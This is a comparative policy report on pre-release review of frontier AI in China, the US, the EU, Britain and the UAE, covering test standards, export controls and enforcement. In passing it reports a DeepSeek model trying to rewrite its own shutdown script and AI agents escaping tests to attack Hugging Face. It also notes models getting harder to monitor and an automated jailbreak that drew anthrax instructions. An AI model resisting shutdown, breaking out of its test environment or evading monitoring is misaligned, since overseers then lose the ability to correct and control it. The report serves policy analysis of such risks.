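| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, region or gender | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
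| Harm to other people's rights, such as defamation or loss of privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the assessor can choose the subjects of the other 870. Two further banks contain at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. All three banks need updating at least once a month.

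Suppose that a small company in Hangzhou tests a new chatbot:

- **Checking by hand:** Staff draw 1,000 questions from the main bank and find that 926 answers contain none of the 31 risks. The pass mark is 90%, so the chatbot passes with 92.6%.
- **Checking with software:** A filter examines the answers to another 1,000 questions and accepts 911. This is also a pass.
- **Questions to refuse:** The chatbot refuses 279 of 300, or 93%. It needs 95%, which is 285, so it fails.
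- **Questions to answer:** The chatbot refuses 9 of 300, or 3%. The limit is 5%, which is 15, so it passes.

The company retrains the chatbot to be more cautious. It now refuses 291 of the questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 24 of those it should answer, which is too many to pass. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers to political questions rather than refuse them all.

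The 90% mark is fairly lenient. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, and all 31 risks are scored together. If the bank contained only 50 questions on separatism, about 25 of them would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a chatbot that got every one wrong would lose only 2.5 points. A chatbot whose true rate was 89% would also pass a single 1,000-question check by chance about one time in six.

The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Inspectors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96% must be clean. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

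### Severe risks, internal models and open weights

The standard's 31 risks do not include skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over a model. An answer containing malware might count as prohibited content, but the standard does not test whether the malware works. A chatbot with the hacking skill of Mythos Preview could pass if it gave acceptable answers to the test questions.

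Chinese experts and officials have discussed these dangers outside the filing system. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers weapons knowledge and loss of control but is only guidance. In February 2026, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own tests of frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

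In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compare Chinese rules with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with US state laws. They see a convergence on frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to testing for dangerous abilities and preparing safeguards. The filing standard still does not include such policies.

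The Interim Measures exempt research and products that the public can't use, so they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. China's filing rules have the same gap as the June order and would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

The Interim Measures regulate services, and a company that only publishes a model's weights isn't obviously providing one. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights in China has to file it, but foreign users can download the weights without any such check.

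### DeepSeek's new release policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that covers much of what the filing standard leaves out. It names four severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company will assess its web and API services separately from its open-weight releases, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)).

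Publishing weights requires separate approval because the weights don't include the filters on DeepSeek's own servers. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test the model without those guardrails.

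Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how the company will sort models into three tiers for each risk:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier of closed models | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
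| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines, and committee approval |

Comparing a model with what people can already download makes sense, because another model of the same ability adds little to what attackers can do. Anthropic had made a similar argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak. But the baseline rises whenever any company publishes a stronger open model. After several small increases, DeepSeek could assign L1 to a model that would have needed special approval a year earlier. The red lines are meant to prevent this at the higher tiers.

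The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. Liu does not mention government approval. Liu notes that it is uncertain whether companies will follow such policies when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### Export controls on models

The Chinese government came closer to regulating dangerous abilities on October 16, 2026, when it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The government's reasons included keeping AI under human control, according to Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

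The draft would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about one trillion when it came out in July 2025. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained that companies could not export models trained on the state's "core data", and that models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would also ban exports of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

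These controls are much less strict on ordinary use than the American order against Fable 5, which cut off hosted use. Foreigners could still use even a restricted Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. The draft mainly covers transfers of the technology itself, for example when a company installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad.

Open-weight releases get favourable treatment. Technology that is already public is exempt, and future open-source releases would receive automatic licences almost as soon as a company applied. This is convenient for developers, but officials could later start asking questions when companies apply.

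Companies must already register certain transfers while the draft is under consideration. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists sales of technology, licences for use abroad, and deals that put technology under a foreign owner's control. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice. This power resembles the American "is informed" letter, although the Chinese announcement requires registration, not a licence.

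On October 22, the broadcaster's affiliate reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)). The two companies did not immediately comment. If registration gives a company rights, it works more like an approval than its name suggests. Both companies apparently finished registering within a week, which does not suggest that the government is trying to stop open-weight releases.

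Officials had considered a tougher policy than the October draft, which does not affect most hosted access. In July, Reuters reported that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That policy would have given the state real control over releases.

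### How the state steers development

China has had a national AI plan since 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, is mostly about using AI. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Targets like these push hospitals, factories and local governments to buy AI but leave developers a lot of freedom over how to build it.

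**Money and computing.** In January 2025 the government set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national AI investment fund. Cities also help companies pay for computing, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers in July 2025. Such support is useful for a start-up but small compared with private spending. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the national fund.

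**Chips.** Officials have pressed companies much more directly over their choice of chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later the newspaper reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

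The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. The state influenced DeepSeek's work and may have delayed it, but could not get the model trained on Huawei's chips. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that by December 2026 Huawei's newer chips were handling substantial live traffic for one DeepSeek model, though running a finished model is generally easier than training one.

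**State laboratories.** The government directly funds research at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and others. These laboratories train models and publish research, but the Chinese models that CAISI treated as the country's strongest in 2025 and 2026 came from companies. Some of those companies have also received state money. Z.ai, for example, took investment from several city governments' funds in 2025.

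Chinese company law requires firms to allow Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. The state has also taken small stakes, sometimes called golden shares, in technology companies. A fund linked to the CAC bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat. Another fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. These stakes mainly help officials supervise online content, and there is little public evidence that they let the party choose research projects. Such influence would be hard to see from outside, because founders have no reason to disclose phone calls from officials.

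**Staff and investors.** In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Such restrictions keep knowledge in the country but don't determine how researchers use it. Officials also watch foreign takeovers. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Companies must now register such deals.

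### Evidence that the companies decide

DeepSeek began as a project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early work. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but access to advanced chips. In October 2026, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both private firms. The next month, the business newspaper Yicai reported in a headline that there were 31 investors and that Liang still had control.

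Alibaba is publicly traded and funds its AI research mostly from its own business. Moonshot is a start-up whose backers include Alibaba. The two companies compete fiercely on price and release similar models within weeks of each other. A central planner would have little reason to pay for so much duplicated work.

Chinese companies' open-weight releases are weaker evidence of their independence from the state. DeepSeek chose to publish its weights for its own reasons, but the government also favors open source and says so in its export proposal. When a company and the state want the same thing, outsiders can't tell who is deciding. It would be easier to tell if a company wanted to publish a model that officials wanted kept secret, but no such conflict has become public.

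"State-directed" fairly describes some Chinese AI work, especially in state laboratories and in the choice of chips, but it fits the research of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot much less well. The Chinese government can limit these companies' hardware, foreign deals and public products, and those limits affect which models they can build. The US government also steers AI companies through permits, contracts and joint research, though it interferes less with whom they hire, where their staff travel or what their chatbots say about politics.

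### Has Washington moved towards China's model?

The day after CAISI announced its May 2026 testing agreements, Carvao (2026) argued in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the American policy closely resembled a tool China already had. Officials in both countries want to see a model early because it may be too late to act after release. Carvao acknowledged that China's system is tied to censorship and state supervision, and warned that without clear limits, American testing could gradually become licensing. That warning looked sensible seven weeks later, when GPT-5.6 had a limited launch.

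| | China | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Controlling public content | Preventing cyberattacks |
| Legal basis | Binding rules for public services | A voluntary order, with export controls and contracts in the background |
| What it covers | Almost any chatbot for the public | A small number of closed frontier models |
| Test and pass mark | Published | Classified |
| Launching without review | Illegal for a service that must file | Legal |
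| Foreign use of hosted models | Outside the draft export controls | Blocked for two models in June |

The Chinese and US systems are most alike in how they treat companies. Companies in both countries have treated an official's agreement as something they needed before launch, although China calls its procedure a filing and the United States calls its own voluntary. Large developers also help shape the rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the named drafters of the Chinese standard, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the August framework.

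The purposes of Chinese and American reviews are much further apart. Chinese reviewers check whether a chatbot's answers violate rules on speech, while American reviewers check whether a model can break into computers. The American order against "woke" AI also imposes a political test, but only on models that federal agencies buy.

China is more open about its rules than the United States. Chinese developers can read the 31 risks, build the question banks and estimate their scores before they file. American developers cannot read the NSA's threshold, and most have not seen the framework. China's export proposal had a 30-day public comment period, whereas Commerce took Fable 5 offline with a confidential letter. Chinese officials can, however, use their own questions and need not explain a refusal clearly.

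The courts are the strongest reason not to equate the Chinese and American systems. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but the party leads the courts, and no AI developer is known to have challenged the CAC over a refused filing. An American developer that thinks a review is unlawful can sue in courts that sometimes rule against the government. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Pentagon, although neither concerned a launch review.

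## How Europe, Britain and the Gulf states compare

The European Union (EU) legally requires several things that the US government only asks for. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models, including American companies that sell in Europe, to look for serious risks, reduce them and report accidents. Britain has no such law, but its testing institute is much better funded than CAISI. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the state owns or funds the leading developers, so it can influence a release as their owner.

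### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's strictest rules for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the EU threshold if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones.

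A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and be covered.

The threshold can miss strong models trained with relatively little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The rules would cover a model like that only if the Commission designated it.

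A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. Open-weight models in this group are not exempt, whereas the American August framework excludes them.

### From notification to sale

Most large developers follow a code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. Suppose that the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of the June order, has signed the code and wants to sell the model in Europe:

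- **During training:** The developer notifies the Commission that Heron will pass the threshold.
- **Before launch:** It tests Heron, including with simulated attacks, and reduces the risks it finds. It then sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model, the risk assessment and the precautions.
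- **Launch:** The developer can start selling Heron without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.
- **After launch:** It keeps assessing the risks, protects the model against theft and reports serious incidents.

The EU review covers risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it is much broader than the June order's. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also tells signatories to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. Both affect risk, as the Hugging Face attack and the British cyber tests showed. The code suggests staged access as a precaution, so a European regulator could, under published rules, expect a limited launch like GPT-5.6's.

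*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

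The main weakness is that officials rely heavily on what companies tell them. In a November 2026 letter, several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including how much computing power they use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their request is reasonable because a developer that miscounts its training computation might never enter the system.

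### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still started on schedule.

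The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

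The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But it soon sent its first formal requests for information, on August 24, and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about their safety duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this first use of the new powers (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

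In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were getting harder to monitor. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

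It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins, and lawyers disagree about its reach, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests inside the companies. But the Act's list of duties, reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

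The Commission's case is probably strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general sale two days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If that model was already available in Europe, OpenAI would struggle to describe it as purely a research project. The case is weaker for the unreleased model that took part in the attack. OpenAI could also argue that the attack came before August 2, 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began, although the duties already applied.

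### Can the Commission stop a release?

The European Commission can't veto a launch in advance, because the Act has no approval step. But *Article 93* of the Act allows it, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined, so this is a much stronger request than the one OpenAI received in June. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said publicly on September 11 that the EU could use these measures "in extreme cases".

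It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 93 before a model's first sale. Withdrawing or recalling a model makes sense only once customers have it. The power to restrict a model's availability might cover an upcoming launch, but no court has ruled on this. The Commission could probably remove a dangerous model from the European market, but a developer could sell it there until the Commission acted.

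Officials can also negotiate under Article 93. If a developer promises to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement over Fable 5 was similar, but it was based on confidential letters. An EU company, or an American one selling in the EU, could challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts.

An EU order would have limited effect on a model's risks, because the company could keep using the model outside the EU and copies of an open-weight model would stay in circulation.

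The AI Office may also be too small for the work. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

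### How Britain tests models without legal powers

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. According to AISI's website, it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. That budget, about $88 million, is roughly six times what the Institute for Progress estimates CAISI received for 2026.

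UK AISI can't make a company hand over a model. Companies cooperate because they get expert testing and because a well-regarded government institute makes their safety claims more credible. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature published in The Star.

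The institute appeals to companies partly because it finds faults they can repair. The feature describes how four of the institute's experts used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But companies don't tell it how they train their best models, so it has to infer a lot from how the models behave.

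UK AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does. UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also releases research and a free testing tool called Inspect, which other national institutes use. It shares some findings only with certain companies and agencies, partly because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers.

The British institute's access to models depends on Washington as well as on the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute lost access for 17 days after the White House requested in September that American agencies test new models first. They suggest that the institute put more effort into supporting British testing companies and researching ways to verify developers' claims, so that it would still be useful if its access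 became less reliable.

### The British debate over a law

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but by November 2026 Britain still had no frontier AI law. A House of Commons committee listed ten gaps that month in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). They include the lack of any legal right to test models, any requirement to report incidents and any power to halt a release. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

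In October the British government said only that it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but Britain has no frontier AI law that would let him enforce this.

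The argument against giving UK AISI legal powers is that companies may be less open with a regulator. OpenAI's engineers might have been more guarded when working with the institute on GPT-5 if its officials could have fined the company for what they found. Parliament could reduce this problem by leaving the testing to the institute and giving another body the power to punish companies.

A legal right of access would help Britain if a company stopped cooperating, but it might not help in a dispute with the US government. As written, the June export-control letter to Anthropic also applied to British government testers, and a British law could not have cancelled it.

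### State-owned developers in the Emirates

In the UAE, most work on large models comes from organisations that the state owns, funds or influences through senior officials. Three of them in Abu Dhabi, the capital, are the most important:

| Organisation | Connection to the state | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Part of the Abu Dhabi government's research council | Falcon, since 2023 |
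| G42 | Chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed; investors include the state fund Mubadala | Jais, an Arabic and English model, 2023 |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | Public university | Jais, with G42; K2 Think, 2025 |

G42 isn't wholly state-owned. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and took a board seat.

TII came closest to the frontier in 2023. Its Falcon 40B briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models, and that September it published Falcon 180B, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which would put the model below the EU threshold. TII then moved towards smaller models that are cheaper to run. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, had 34 billion.

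These models compete with other small open models and are useful in Arabic, but don't match the best American or Chinese ones. The university built K2 Think on Qwen2.5, a Chinese model from Alibaba, so state funding doesn't guarantee technical independence. The foreign models CAISI chose for comparison in 2025 and 2026 were Chinese.

The UAE needs American export licences to buy the best Nvidia chips. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could allow the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year. Licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. It gave the same allowance to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

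Even that smaller number would be enough for a large training run. If each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity, 35,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. A shortage of chips alone therefore doesn't explain why Emirati models are behind. The developers also need experienced researchers and good training data, and G42 may prefer to sell computing power to customers. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, the first large cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus.

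The UAE isn't known to have a law that requires developers to submit frontier models for review before release. Even without such a law, the state could tell the Technology Innovation Institute not to publish a model, because it owns or funds the institute. The US government might be better placed to stop a very large training run in Abu Dhabi, because it can refuse to license exports of more chips.

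Abu Dhabi has also invested in the American developers OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic through MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. These stakes give Abu Dhabi a financial interest in frontier models but no public role in deciding when the developers release them.

Switzerland's Apertus is a better-documented example of state-funded development than Falcon. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Its developers published the weights, the training code and the methods for preparing the data, so outsiders can check far more about how it was made than UK AISI can about a commercial model. They did not intend it to compete with the strongest closed models.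 Public money can produce a useful open model, but neither Apertus nor Falcon is evidence that a small country can easily keep up with the frontier.

### Five systems compared

| | United States | China | EU | Britain | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary order and agreements; export controls and contracts in the background | Binding rules for public AI services | AI Act | Voluntary agreements | No known review law; state ownership and funding |
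| Trigger | Developer submits a model; classified cyber threshold | Public launch of a chatbot | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | Developer grants access | None known |
| Who tests | CAISI and other agencies | The company; officials can test too | The developer; the AI Office can demand access | UK AISI | The developer |
| Power to block | No general power; export controls took two models offline | Yes, for public services | No advance veto; can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | None specific to frontier models | As owner or funder |
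| What is published | The June order, but neither the framework nor most results on American models | The test standard and a list of accepted services | The law, the code and its signatories; model reports go to officials | Many results on named models, and testing tools | Weights and technical papers for many models |
| State's part in building models | Permits, contracts and joint research | Plans, funding, pressure over chips, and state laboratories | Public computing and research funds | Public computing and research | Owns or funds the main developers |

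The EU has the clearest legal power over American developers, but it has used that power slowly. By early December it was still deciding whether to open a formal investigation into a July break-in. The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours of sending its letter. That speed would be valuable if a model were about to cause serious harm, but Commerce acted before anyone outside government could check its evidence. The EU's procedure gives a company more chance to respond, which better protects against official mistakes but makes the procedure less useful in an emergency.

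Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, which limits what other governments can do. The EU can threaten their sales in a large market, Britain can offer expertise that companies want, and the UAE can offer money, electricity and land for data centres. None of these lets a government inspect a model that an American company uses only internally in the United States, although the EU may try to regulate some internal work through its rules on risks from development.

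The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as putting it on the European market if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to other people. A developer that used an unreleased model to run its European customer service could therefore have the same duties as one that sold the model. The June order has no comparable rule for internal models.
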